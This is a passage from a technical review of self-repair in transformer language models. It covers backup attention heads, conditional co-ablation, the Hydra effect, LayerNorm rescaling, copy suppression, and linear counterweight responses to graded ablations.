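One reason attribution misses heads is saturated attention. When a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, a small change in its input barely alters the attention pattern, so the gradient is close to zero even if a large change would redirect its attention completely. Kramár and colleagues fixed this by recalculating the attention pattern exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after it.

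The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component adds 1.0 directly and causes later components to take away 0.9, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the later change by a tenth, the estimate becomes 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01, only a tenth of the true effect. The improved method, AtP\*, includes a step called GradDrop to break the cancellation. GradDrop blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, recalculates every estimate, and averages the sizes of the results. Of three neurons that the original method had badly underrated and GradDrop corrected, two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which is consistent with cancellation.

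Self-repair also makes a head's direct effect much larger than its total effect. GradDrop can make a main head's contribution easier to see in this case, because blocking the layer that contains the backups also blocks their response. But it does little to reveal a backup in the intact model, where the main heads are still present and a small change to the backup has little effect whichever layer is blocked.

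Kramár and colleagues acknowledge a deeper limit. They judged their estimates against the actual effect of replacing one component at a time. A component has a small actual effect if later ones compensate for its loss, so rating it unimportant counts as correct. Even a perfect version of AtP\* would only reproduce the results of single ablations, which fail to find backups.

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, found a similar problem inside individual heads. Suppose a head splits its attention equally between two tokens that carry the same information. If a researcher suppresses the attention to one token, the weight moves to the other, because attention weights must add up to 1, and the head's output doesn't change. The gradient has the same blind spot:

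gradient for token j = s_j × sum over other tokens k of s_k × (g_j − g_k)

Here s_j is the attention weight on token j, and g_j is how much the output would change if that weight increased. If every token with a sizeable weight is equally useful, all the differences are close to zero, and so is the gradient. Edin and colleagues compare this to a firing squad with two soldiers. Stopping only one of them from shooting doesn't save the prisoner, so testing them one at a time makes it seem that neither is responsible for the death.

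GIM makes three changes to how gradients flow backwards. It flattens the attention weights, so that tokens with different information enter the comparison and their differences no longer vanish. It also holds the rescaling factor fixed. Finally, it halves the gradient wherever two quantities that depend on the same input are multiplied, since an ordinary gradient would count that input twice. On a public benchmark for finding circuits, GIM averaged 2.13 on a faithfulness measure, compared with 1.56 for the next-best method with results on every task. On the benchmark's other measure, it scored about the same as an existing method.

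Edin and colleagues found cases of this repair in every input they examined, but correcting for it seems to account for little of GIM's advantage. They removed GIM's changes one at a time on a related task, which was to identify the input words that matter to an answer. With Gemma-2 2B on a set of yes-or-no questions, the score fell from 0.59 to 0.53 without the flattening, to 0.37 without the fixed rescaling, and to 0.09 without the halving. GIM deals with redundant tokens within a head, and Edin and colleagues did not test whether it finds backup heads.

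Redundancy can make gradients and ablations disagree in the other direction too. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained four-layer models to reverse or sort lists of numbers, and compared each component's gradient size with the accuracy lost by ablating it. The rank correlation was 0.72 for reversing and 0.27 for sorting. In the sorting models, some early components had large gradients, although ablating one lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average. Ye calls them "Gradient Bloats" and concludes that gradients overstate their importance. But ablating them together lowered accuracy by 43.8 points.

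The result could equally mean that the gradients measured the importance of these components correctly and the single ablations did not. Even then, the gradients may overstate that importance, since they were generally larger in early layers and may partly reflect a component's position. The paper describes the joint loss as 14 times what single ablations predict, but it divides by the average single loss instead of their sum, so the real excess is smaller. Ye did not test pretrained models, but the result does show that a method can't be judged by its agreement with single ablations when the components are redundant.

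### Conditional co-ablation

If a backup shows itself only when the main heads are gone, the obvious remedy is to remove the main heads and look again. Gong and colleagues turned this into a method called conditional co-ablation. The analyst supplies a primary set, which here is the three name movers, and the method scores every other head:

1. Run the intact model on a set of prompts (96 in the main experiment) and record the logits.
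2. Ablate one candidate head and measure how much the logits change.
3. Restore the candidate, ablate the whole primary set, and record the logits again.
4. With the primary set still gone, ablate the candidate as well, and measure the change from step 3.
5. Subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4.

As a formula, with E for the size of a change:

score of head u = E(change from ablating u, primary set removed) − E(change from ablating u, primary set present)

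A backup scores high because removing it matters much more in step 4. A head that is irrelevant, or equally important in both states, scores about zero. If size is measured by the logit difference, head B in the two-head example would score 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3.

E is the variance of the logit changes across the whole vocabulary, weighted by the probability the intact model gives each token and averaged over prompts. Changes to plausible next tokens count for more, and a shift that raises every logit equally has no effect on E. The method can therefore be used without specifying the right answer. Scoring GPT-2 small's heads takes about six seconds on one GPU, and an 8-billion-parameter model takes six minutes.

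Gong and colleagues also proved that, with a single primary head, the change in a candidate's effect equals the interaction between the two heads, which is the damage from removing both minus the sum of the damage from removing each alone. With several primary heads, they proved that the change is the sum of all interactions between the candidate and the primary set, including those that involve three or more heads. The comparison gives this total without testing every combination.

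### Does it find the backups?

The test is to rank the 141 heads that are not name movers and see how high the eight known backups rank. Gong and colleagues summarise each ranking by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup. A random ranking would score 0.5.

| Score | State of the model | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single ablation | Intact | 0.603 |
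| GradDrop (from AtP\*) | Intact | 0.665 |
| Single ablation | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| GradDrop | Change between the two states | 0.938 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Change between the two states | 0.941 |

GradDrop was the best of the attribution methods tested on the intact model alone. Scoring heads only in the damaged model helps, but heads that were important all along still rank highly. Most of the gain comes from taking the difference between each head's scores in the two models, and it hardly matters which attribution method produces the scores. Gradient methods are evidently good enough to find these backups if one applies them both before and after the removal.

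Despite the AUC of 0.941, only four of the top eight heads in the ranking are known backups, and only six of the top 20. With just eight known backups among 141 heads, a method can have a high AUC and still rank several other heads first. Some of those other heads may also be backups, since the original list had an arbitrary cutoff. To check this, Gong and colleagues made a second list of five dormant name movers, using only measurements on the intact model. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on that list, and single ablation scored 0.444.

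The ability to draw up such a list limits what the impossibility proof means in practice. The proof covers scores computed for each head separately. A score based on how closely a head's activity tracks that of the name movers from prompt to prompt reached an AUC of 0.93 on the original eight, without any ablation. Measuring how much each head attends to the right name gave 0.96, but this requires knowing what a name mover does. The intact model contains plenty of evidence about which heads are backups, but single ablations and gradients are poor at detecting it.

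### Specificity, freezing and completeness

The backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, rather than to damage in general. To test this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in their effects on the logit difference and the whole output. When they used these as the primary set instead, the AUC on new prompts fell to about 0.40, worse than chance. The method doesn't simply favour late layers, where all eight backups sit, because it still scored 0.909 among heads in the last three layers alone. Changes in rescaling don't explain the result either, since the AUC rose to 0.983 when they held the rescaling factor fixed.

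Gong and colleagues used a freezing test to check whether the backup heads' response supports the behaviour. After removing the name movers, they held the eight known backups at their outputs from the intact model, so that the backups could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, about half of the 1.11 that the backups had gained, so other components probably made up some of the loss in turn. Freezing the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation lowered the logit difference by 0.90, and freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation.

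However, a larger loss does not mean a better list of backups. GradDrop's top eight heads include none of the known backups, yet freezing them produced a loss of 1.36. Freezing the eight heads whose activity best tracks the name movers produced a loss of 1.97. The test shows that a group of heads matters in the damaged model, but it doesn't show that those heads are the backups.

The completeness test has a similar weakness. Gong and colleagues measured how much removing the name movers lowers the logit difference in the full model and in a circuit, and took the gap between the two as the circuit's incompleteness. The original circuit without backups had a gap of 0.47. Adding the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation reduced it to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave 0.50. Adding the known backups only reduced it to 0.30, about the same as adding GradDrop's eight heads (0.31).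 The smallest gap, 0.18, came from adding the heads with the largest effects in the damaged model, only one of which is a known backup. A circuit can evidently match the model's response to this one removal without containing the right heads.

Gong and colleagues therefore added a stricter test, which compared the effect of removing the name movers and each method's top eight heads with the effect of removing the name movers and the known backups. Conditional co-ablation came closer than most methods, but its logit differences were still off by 0.99 on average, compared with 1.24 for random heads, a modest advantage given that the intact logit difference is only 2.57. It did better on the model's whole output, where its distance from the target was about a third of that for random heads.

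### How far the method reaches

Conditional co-ablation requires the user to supply the primary set of heads. An incomplete set can still work, since one of the three name movers was enough for an AUC of 0.94. Adding heads from outside the circuit does more harm. One lowered the AUC to 0.92, and four lowered it to 0.74. The method can't be used for a behaviour whose main heads nobody has identified. Like backups, those heads are hard to find because other heads may compensate for their loss.

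The eight name-mover backups are the only ones with an established list to test against. For other backups, Gong and colleagues had to measure repair directly, by removing a set of primary heads, then freezing one other head at a time and recording the extra loss. They tested four kinds of primary head in GPT-2 small, each with three types of prompt. The rank correlation between the scores and the measured repair was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only +0.123. It was +0.204 for name movers and +0.030 for duplicate-token heads. So the scores can pick out a group of strong backups, but they only weakly predict how much repair a typical head does.

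Gong and colleagues also ran a less demanding test on eight other models with up to 8 billion parameters. They removed four induction heads from each model, then ten more heads chosen by each method, and measured the damage to the model's ability to continue a repeated sequence of random tokens. Removing the ten heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than removing random heads in all eight models. But averaged across model families, the damage was 6.7 times that from random heads, compared with 6.9 times for GradDrop on the intact model. A method can do well on this test by finding important heads, whether or not they are backups, so the results are weak evidence that conditional co-ablation's advantage in GPT-2 small extends to other models.

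None of the experiments involved refusal or any other safety behaviour. Two of the eight models, from the Qwen and Llama families, were trained to follow instructions, but Gong and colleagues tested them only on the random sequences.

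## Self-repair across the layers of larger models

The backup name movers were found in one small model, on one kind of sentence. McGrath and colleagues later looked for self-repair in a model more than 50 times the size of GPT-2 small, and Rushing and Nanda looked for it in several model families on ordinary text. Both studies found that later components make up for much of what an ablation removes, though seldom for exactly all of it. A good part of this repair did not involve backup components.

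### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues used a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and tracked the logit of the token that the intact model rated most likely, measured relative to the average logit over the vocabulary. Then they ablated all the attention heads in one layer at a time and recalculated the direct effect of every other layer.

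In their examples, ablating one attention layer made a later one contribute substantially more to the answer. When they ablated the attention in layer 18, the attention in layer 20 became more important, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads to replace lost ones. They admit the name isn't quite accurate, since sometimes only one "head" grows and the replacement is usually incomplete.

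Late MLP layers often lowered the score of the top answer, an effect McGrath and colleagues call erasure. Removing the attention layer that promoted the answer also made these MLP layers lower its score by less.

To measure the whole response, they added up the changes downstream:

compensation = change in direct effects of later attention layers + change in direct effects of later MLP layers

Compensation was strongest at the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logits. At that rate, removing a direct effect of 2.0 would lower the answer's logit by only 0.6. Ablating early layers instead had large total effects but almost no direct effects, because later components depend on what the early ones compute.

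At layer 23 in the study, the size of the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensation. This figure measures how regular the compensation was from prompt to prompt, not how much of the loss the model recovered. Almost all of the compensation at that layer came from MLP layers that erased less, so the most predictable case of the Hydra effect involved hardly any takeover by other attention heads.

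A toy model in the study shows why the distinction matters for interpreting an ablation that does no harm. An early component adds 2.0 to a score. In one version, a later component always cancels whatever the early one adds, so the result is 0 with or without the early component. In another version, the later component adds 2.0 only when the early one fails, so the result is 2.0 either way. Ablating the early component changes nothing in either version, but only the second contains a backup.

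Ablating whole layers can't show which heads respond. It also doesn't show whether the later attention layer replaced only the ablated layer's direct contribution to the answer, or also the information that the ablated layer would have passed on.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads, mainly in Pythia-1B. They used a million tokens from The Pile, the model's training dataset, and measured the logit of the actual next token. As before, self-repair is the gap between a head's direct and total effects.

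Most heads contribute much to the right token only occasionally, so an average over all tokens mostly reflects cases where the head has little effect. To compare models, Rushing and Nanda therefore kept only the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. On those tokens, many heads in the later layers of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models showed self-repair. Self-repair is evidently not limited to name copying or factual recall, but these averages cover the tokens where each head matters most, so they are less informative about typical text.

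The repair was incomplete on average and varied widely. In Pythia-410M, heads that looked reliably repaired on average were barely repaired on some tokens and fully or excessively repaired on others. When the repair exceeded a helpful head's direct effect, removing the head raised the correct token's logit. For some heads with sizeable direct effects, the change in the logit had no clear relation to the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism, although Ahmad and colleagues have since argued for one.

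Incomplete repair hinders circuit research less than full repair would. Rushing and Nanda point out that an analyst usually only needs to separate important heads from unimportant ones, and that a few heads are far more important than the rest. A head with ten times the effect of its neighbours will still stand out if repair hides half of that effect. Repair is a problem when it is nearly complete, as with the name movers, or when it hides more of one borderline head's effect than another's.

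### Repair by rescaling

Some heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B also showed self-repair, even though no head or MLP comes after them. In this model, each layer's heads and MLP run in parallel, so only the final rescaling, usually a form of normalization called LayerNorm, can respond. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the final vector's entries from each entry, then divides the result by a factor S proportional to its length.

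If ablation changes the factor from S to S′, the right token's logit changes by

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Here ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect, and it is usually negative. The first term is the increase in the existing logit from a smaller divisor. The second is the loss of the head's direct effect, which the same rescaling slightly enlarges. The table uses made-up logits and direct effects, and assumes that S/S′ = 1.02 and that the replacement output adds nothing to the correct token's logit.

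| Right token's logit | Head's direct effect | Boost from rescaling | Loss of the head | Change in logit | Self-repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.5 | +0.20 | −0.51 | −0.31 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.1 | +0.20 | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.5 | +0.04 | −0.51 | −0.47 | 0.03 |

A 2% change in the divisor adds back more than a third of the head's direct effect in the first row. In the second row, it adds back twice the direct effect, so the logit rises even though no other component has changed its output. The size of the boost depends on the existing logit, which comes mostly from other components. This probably explains some of the variation between tokens and some of the overshooting.

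The rescaling also raises other tokens' logits. A rival token with a logit of 8 gains 0.16 while the correct token, at 10, gains 0.20, so the correct token's lead grows by only 0.04. Rescaling therefore matters much less in studies that measure a logit difference.

Ablating a head shortens the final vector most when the head's output points in the same direction as that vector. If the output has length 1 and the final vector has length 25, removing an output that points in the same direction leaves a length of 24, and S/S′ is 1.04. If the output were at right angles to everything else in the vector, the length would fall only to 24.98. When a head strongly promotes the right token, other components are usually promoting it as well, so their outputs tend to point the same way. A replacement output from unrelated text is unlikely to point that way, so it doesn't restore the lost length.

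Rushing and Nanda checked this on a head in Pythia-160M that showed the effect well. On the 2% of tokens where the head had its largest direct effect, the divisor shrank 91% of the time under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

They estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers and models. Because dividing by a tiny direct effect gives extremely large percentages, they limited each token's value to between 0 and 100%, and they describe the result as a sign that the mechanism exists rather than a precise measurement. Elsewhere they give 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. For example, if all the mechanisms together restored 60% of a direct effect, rescaling that restored 30% of the direct effect would account for half of the repair.

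Rescaling accounts for a smaller share in studies of other quantities. Gupta and colleagues measured a logit difference in GPT-2 XL and found that rescaling accounted for about 0.14 of the 0.97 logits of repair. Ahmad and colleagues found that it accounted for no more than 4.5% of the responses they checked.

Whether rescaling counts as repair depends partly on how one calculates the direct effect. The usual method holds the divisor fixed. Another method subtracts the head's output from the final vector and rescales what is left. With this second method, the head in the table's first row has a direct effect of 0.31 and no self-repair. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared the two methods for every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 passages. The results differed by 49% of the average size of the effect.

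Baroni and colleagues also replaced the changing divisors in GPT-2 models with constants, one at a time, while fine-tuning the models. The largest model's prediction error rose only slightly. Since the models can largely do without the changing divisors, these are unlikely to have developed as protection against damage. This supports Rushing and Nanda's view that this kind of repair is a side effect of ablation.

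### Anti-erasure in neurons

McGrath and colleagues saw erasure weaken in late MLP layers. This weakening, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure, also restores part of the logit without a backup.

They traced the repair to individual neurons, the units whose outputs add up to an MLP layer's output. In Pythia-160M, they ablated a head just before the last MLP layer and examined the tokens on which that layer repaired the most. The neuron responsible for the largest repair had usually been lowering the right token's logit, and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole usually raised that logit, so its total output would have hidden this erasure.

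A few neurons can do a lot of the repair. Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head in Llama-7B. On more than 40% of the tokens they examined, the most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect by itself. But the neurons responsible change with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens.

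These figures don't measure anti-erasure's share of all self-repair, which Rushing and Nanda chose not to calculate. Picking the most helpful of 11,008 neurons after the fact is bound to find a large contribution. They estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the last layer also changed a little, in directions that partly cancelled out, so the repair from the top few neurons can add up to more than the repair from the whole layer.

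### Copy suppression

Some attention heads also lower the scores of likely answers. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained one such head in GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers in the Mary-and-John circuit. In the text "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love", a word that has already appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which leaves more probability for "war".

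To test this account, they kept only the part of the head's output that fitted it and replaced the rest with averages. On a large sample of web text, this preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. So the head isn't specific to the task where it was first noticed, in which it seemed to work against the right answer.

In the Mary-and-John task, the head has less to suppress once the name movers are gone. McDougall and colleagues calculated how much each later head contributes to the repair:

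share of head = (its direct effect after ablation − its direct effect before) ÷ sum of the same change over all later heads

The two negative heads together account for 39% of the repair. This helps explain why Gong and colleagues found that about half of the repair came from heads outside the eight known backups. If that share was the same in their version of the experiment, the two negative heads would supply about three-quarters of that half.

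The backup heads work differently, attending less to a name when the name movers are copying it and more once the name movers are removed. McDougall and colleagues also removed only the part of the name movers' output that directly promotes the right name, and most backups hardly responded. They must be reacting to some other part of that output, which nobody has identified.

The 39% comes from one task in one model. McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in Pythia models, but in a weaker form.

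### Less repair in the largest models

Self-repair appears in models of many sizes, but those results don't show whether it grows or shrinks with size, because removing one head does more damage in some models than in others. Gupta and colleagues therefore matched the damage across six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. In each model, they removed enough of the heads that copy the right name to take away about 0.8 logits of direct effect, then measured how far the logit difference fell. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

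| Pythia model | Direct effect removed | Fall in logit difference | Share made up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smaller models overcompensated, favouring the right name slightly more than before the damage. The two largest made up for only about a third of it.

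One reason is that the larger models suppress the right name less. The suppressing heads took away about 1.1 logits in the intact 410M model and only 0.2 in the 12B model, so there was much less suppression to lift. Gupta and colleagues suspect that smaller models build up too strong a prediction in their middle layers and then correct it. In the four smaller models, the logit difference did rise above its final value partway through and then fall, while in the two largest it peaked at the output.

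The other heads also restored less on balance in the larger models, though they still responded. When Gupta and colleagues held the responding backups in the 12B model at their normal outputs, the fall in the logit difference grew from 0.58 to 0.88. Thirty-four heads supplied most of the positive changes in the 12B model, compared with one in the 1B model. Some heads' responses may have cancelled each other out, but the study did not test this.

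These results don't contradict the 70% repair in Chinchilla, since McGrath and colleagues removed whole attention layers and tested factual recall. But they do show that a large model won't necessarily tolerate the same damage as a small one. If the trend holds for other tasks, ablating heads may also be less misleading in large models, because self-repair hides less of the damage.

### Why models repair themselves

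Users don't remove heads from a model while it's running. A mechanism that only helped after such damage would waste parameters, so it's puzzling that training produces one.

Self-repair doesn't require dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suggested as its cause. The Chinchilla model showed the Hydra effect even though it was trained without any form of dropout, and the Pythia models were trained without it too. McGrath and colleagues say that they disproved the hypothesis, but dropout could still strengthen self-repair in models such as GPT-2.

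There is only weak evidence that dropout increases self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that fine-tuning GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task steadily increased the self-repair of one name mover head, before an abrupt shift. The paper suggests that dropout and a growing number of backup heads were responsible, but it did not repeat the training without dropout, so the additional training on the task could have had the same effect.

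McGrath and colleagues suggested a substitute they call "natural dropout". If training updates occasionally break a component, a network that can work without it will do better during the rest of training, even if nothing breaks afterwards. They offer this as a conjecture, and nobody seems to have observed training updates breaking components in this way.

Self-repair may also be a by-product of behaviour that helps an intact model. Training penalises confident mistakes heavily. Raising the probability of one token from 99% to 99.9% lowers the loss by about 0.009 if that token is right, but raises it by about 2.3 if the token is wrong and the right one's probability shrinks in proportion. A component that weakens strong predictions can therefore lower the overall loss, and it will weaken them less when an ablation has already done so.

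*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports that the final layer suppresses correct answers and interprets this as a guard against overconfidence. Its explanation for the final MLP layer is based only on GPT-2 models. McDougall and colleagues found that removing the direct effect of the head they studied changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident. They caution that this may be incidental, because the head could have formed to stop earlier heads from copying words too readily. Either purpose would produce self-repair as a side effect, but neither explains why some backups start to promote the answer themselves.

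### Iterative inference

A broader explanation of self-repair is iterative inference. On this view, the residual stream holds a provisional prediction of the next token, which each layer refines. Several heads may be able to perform the same task, and the first to perform it leaves a signal in the stream that the task is done. If that head is missing, so is the signal, and a later head performs the task instead, without any special mechanism for detecting damage.

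Some evidence supports the view that layers gradually improve the model's prediction. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that, in every layer of the network, the output pointed at least partly away from the direction in which prediction error rises fastest at least 95% of the time. When Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, the models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy. They should have failed more often if each layer needed the finished output of the one before.

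Lad and colleagues also found that models with more layers were more robust, even though repair was weaker in larger Pythia models. This may be because one layer is a smaller part of a deeper model, so losing it does less damage.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families, layers in the second half of the model contribute much less than those in the first, and skipping them has a much smaller effect on later computation. The study concludes that the extra depth mainly serves to make finer adjustments.

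None of this shows that later heads will take over a missing head's job, but Rushing and Nanda offer more direct evidence. When they fed some heads' outputs back into those heads' own inputs, certain heads contributed less, in proportion to how much was fed back, while others contributed more. The decrease would be expected if a head's output included a signal that the job was done. The backup name movers also copy names on ordinary text when no head has been removed. When Rushing and Nanda gave these backup heads the residual stream from the point where the name movers normally read it, the backups began copying names in the Mary-and-John task as well.

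Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, the layers of intact models tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added, which complicates the idea of steady improvement. The pattern emerged during pretraining, the main phase of training on large amounts of text. When the researchers removed a layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer stopped reversing it and instead pushed in the same direction as the removed contribution, most strongly in the early layers.

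They suggest that one layer adds several possible features of the text and the next removes those that don't fit the context. They did not test this directly, but it would still be a form of iterative inference, with guesses that get worse before they get better. The correction was absent in GPT-2 and in Microsoft's Phi models, and they tentatively link its absence to dropout. If dropout is the cause, it would discourage one kind of compensation, yet GPT-2 small has the best-documented backup heads.

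A model can cope with damage without being trained on it. Garg and Beck trained their small transformers only on correct number sequences, yet the models often coped with corrupted ones. Recovering from a bad input differs from recovering from a missing head, but the result makes it more plausible that self-repair arises from ordinary training.

Iterative inference probably can't explain how every head behaves. Rushing and Nanda have the impression, which they call anecdotal, that later heads don't make up for the loss of induction heads or previous-token heads. Almost any text requires these basic operations, so the model may rely on dedicated heads for them. Other operations, such as those of the S-inhibition heads, depend on a chain of earlier steps and may be impractical to repeat in several layers. If this is right, redundancy should be greatest among late heads that promote an answer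 directly, and ablation should more accurately measure the importance of the heads that prepare information for them.

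## Does damage trigger self-repair, or only reveal it?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the components that compensate after an ablation already counteract the main signal in the intact model, and that ablation only lifts this opposition. If they are right, self-repair doesn't need any mechanism that reacts to damage, and the name "backup head" is misleading because it suggests a part that sits idle until something breaks.

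An ordinary ablation can't settle the question because it compares only two states of the model. A component that switches on when the signal disappears can give the same two measurements as one that was already responding in proportion to the signal. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal gradually.

### A scale for ablations

They used pairs of statements that differ in one detail and have opposite answers, such as "The Louvre is in Paris" and "The Louvre is in Rome". A neuron that helps the model to tell true from false has a different activation on each. The dose measures how much of this difference remains after an intervention:

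dose = (inserted value − midpoint) ÷ half the difference

The midpoint is the average of the neuron's activations on the two statements. The difference is its activation on the statement being tested minus its activation on the partner. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged. At 0, the neuron carries no information about which of the two statements is the input, and at −1 it carries the signal for the opposite answer.

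Zero and mean ablation insert a fixed value regardless of this scale. In the made-up example below, a neuron has an average activation of 2.6 over a reference set, and the researcher ablates it on the true statement of each pair.

| Activation on true and false statement | Midpoint | Dose from zero ablation | Dose from mean ablation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 and −1 | 2 | −0.67 | +0.2 |
| 4 and 3 | 3.5 | −7 | −1.8 |

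None of the four ablations simply removes the signal. On the first pair, zero ablation inserts an opposite signal two-thirds as strong as the original, while mean ablation leaves a fifth of the original in place. On the second pair, both ablations are extreme relative to the signal because the neuron barely distinguishes the two statements, so even a modest change is large by comparison.

Doses in real models have the same spread. Mean ablation gives an average dose of about 0 if the reference set is balanced, but the dose was as far as 5.1 from zero on some of Ahmad and colleagues' pairs. In GPT-2 small, mean ablation of two name movers gave median doses close to 0, but the dose fell outside −1 to +1 on 8% of pairs for one head and 40% for the other. Resample ablation with prompts from the same task gives a dose of roughly +1 or −1 with about equal probability, depending on whether the replacement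 prompt has the same answer.

### The linear law

Ahmad and colleagues claim that a later component's contribution to the right answer follows a straight line:

contribution = own + gain × dose

A component's "own" contribution is what it contributes when the main neurons carry no signal about the answer. Its gain is how much its contribution changes per unit of dose. A component with a negative gain is called a counterweight, and one with a positive gain is called a relay because it passes the main signal on.

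To measure a later component's contribution, they first set the main neurons to a chosen dose. They then replaced the later component's activation with the one it has on the partner statement when the main neurons are at the mirror-image dose, and recorded how much the model's margin for the right answer fell. This measure includes effects that pass through still later components, whereas most studies of self-repair measure the direct effect.

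Suppose a hypothetical counterweight has an own value of −0.1 and a gain of −0.4. In the intact model, where the dose is 1, it contributes −0.1 − 0.4 = −0.5, which counts against the right answer. At a dose of 0 it contributes −0.1, and at −1 it contributes −0.1 + 0.4 = +0.3. An ablation that removed exactly the signal would therefore raise the counterweight's contribution by 0.4 logits. A researcher would record that as self-repair, although neither the own value nor the gain has changed.

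The law could also explain some of the token-to-token variation in self-repair that Rushing and Nanda found. If the dose differs between prompts, the same counterweight will compensate by different amounts. Ahmad and colleagues did not test this on ordinary text.

### True and false statements in four models

The main experiments used instruction-tuned Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model judged whether the statements in a set of pairs were true or false, and the researchers kept only the pairs for which it judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model. They measured the average logit of "true" and its variants minus the average logit of "false" and its variants, and reversed the sign for false statements.

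They chose 97 components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth or falsehood in any language. Most were MLP neurons, and the rest were mainly parts of attention heads. One neuron in Llama and two in each of the other models accounted for much of the judgement. Giving these neurons the opposite signal reduced the margin by 53% to 57%, but the models still favoured the right answer on average.

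Of the 97 components, 81 come after a core neuron and so can respond to it. Of those 81, 68 had gains reliably different from zero, 52 negative and 16 positive. One Gemma neuron that promotes the word "wrong" contributed −1.42 logits on true statements and −0.72 on false ones in the intact model. At a dose of −1, it contributed +0.47 on true statements and +0.61 on false ones, making up for 17% and 25% of the lost margin, respectively.

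The figure of 68 is weaker evidence for a straight line than it may seem, because it came from a test of only whether the gain differed from zero. To check whether the relationship was linear, Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measured at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance in the new measurements, depending on the model, with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. The lines needed separate own values for true and false statements. With a single own value, the predictions for Mistral were worse than guessing each component's average.

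Since the new doses lie between the old ones, almost any smooth curve would have predicted them fairly well. Straight segments between neighbouring measurements had about a quarter of the squared error of the fitted lines, and a quadratic curve had about a sixth. The response is therefore gradual and roughly linear, with some real curvature. It usually levels off beyond −1, so Ahmad and colleagues claim the law only for doses between −1 and +1, the range that natural activations cover.

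They also tested whether the gains were related to the models' fixed weights. For each later component, they calculated how closely the directions it reads from the residual stream match the direction a core neuron writes. Components with closer matches tended to have larger gains, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. This suggests that the gain is not just a product of the intervention. But the match can't be used to distinguish a counterweight from a relay, and it correlates about as strongly with the component's contribution in the intact model, so it doesn't isolate the gain. The researchers found the same compensation in all four models before instruction tuning, so it evidently comes from pretraining.

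### The name-copying circuit again

The true/false experiments mostly concern neurons. The 18 parts of attention heads that passed the test had typical gains at most a third as large as the neurons'. The main evidence for whole heads comes from the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small. This circuit has the further advantage that Wang and colleagues chose its components years earlier.

Here the core was two of the three name movers, and the dose ranged from the right name to the wrong one. Of the ten circuit heads in later layers, seven fit the law under a test that this time also required a roughly linear response, and all seven had negative gains. The seven include five backup name movers and the third name mover, which contributes more when the other two weaken.

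The copy-suppression head has by far the largest gain, −0.89, and the next largest is −0.13. The clearest counterweight is therefore a head that McDougall and colleagues had already shown to work against likely answers in the intact model. The evidence for a standing response in the backup heads is much weaker.

The other suppressing head had a curved response. McDougall and colleagues had found that the two suppressing heads compensate for each other, because after one lowers a word's score, the other has less to suppress. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled the copy-suppression head together with the name movers, the curve became nearly straight. The last two heads, both backups, had gains too small to distinguish from zero.

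The count of seven depends on choices in the analysis. All ten heads passed when the researchers used a different reference value for the swaps, and two dropped out when they excluded the intact model from the fit.

### Standing opposition or dormant backups?

Gong and colleagues instead describe the backup heads in this circuit as dormant until the name movers are removed. Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore looks for heads that matter more after the removal.

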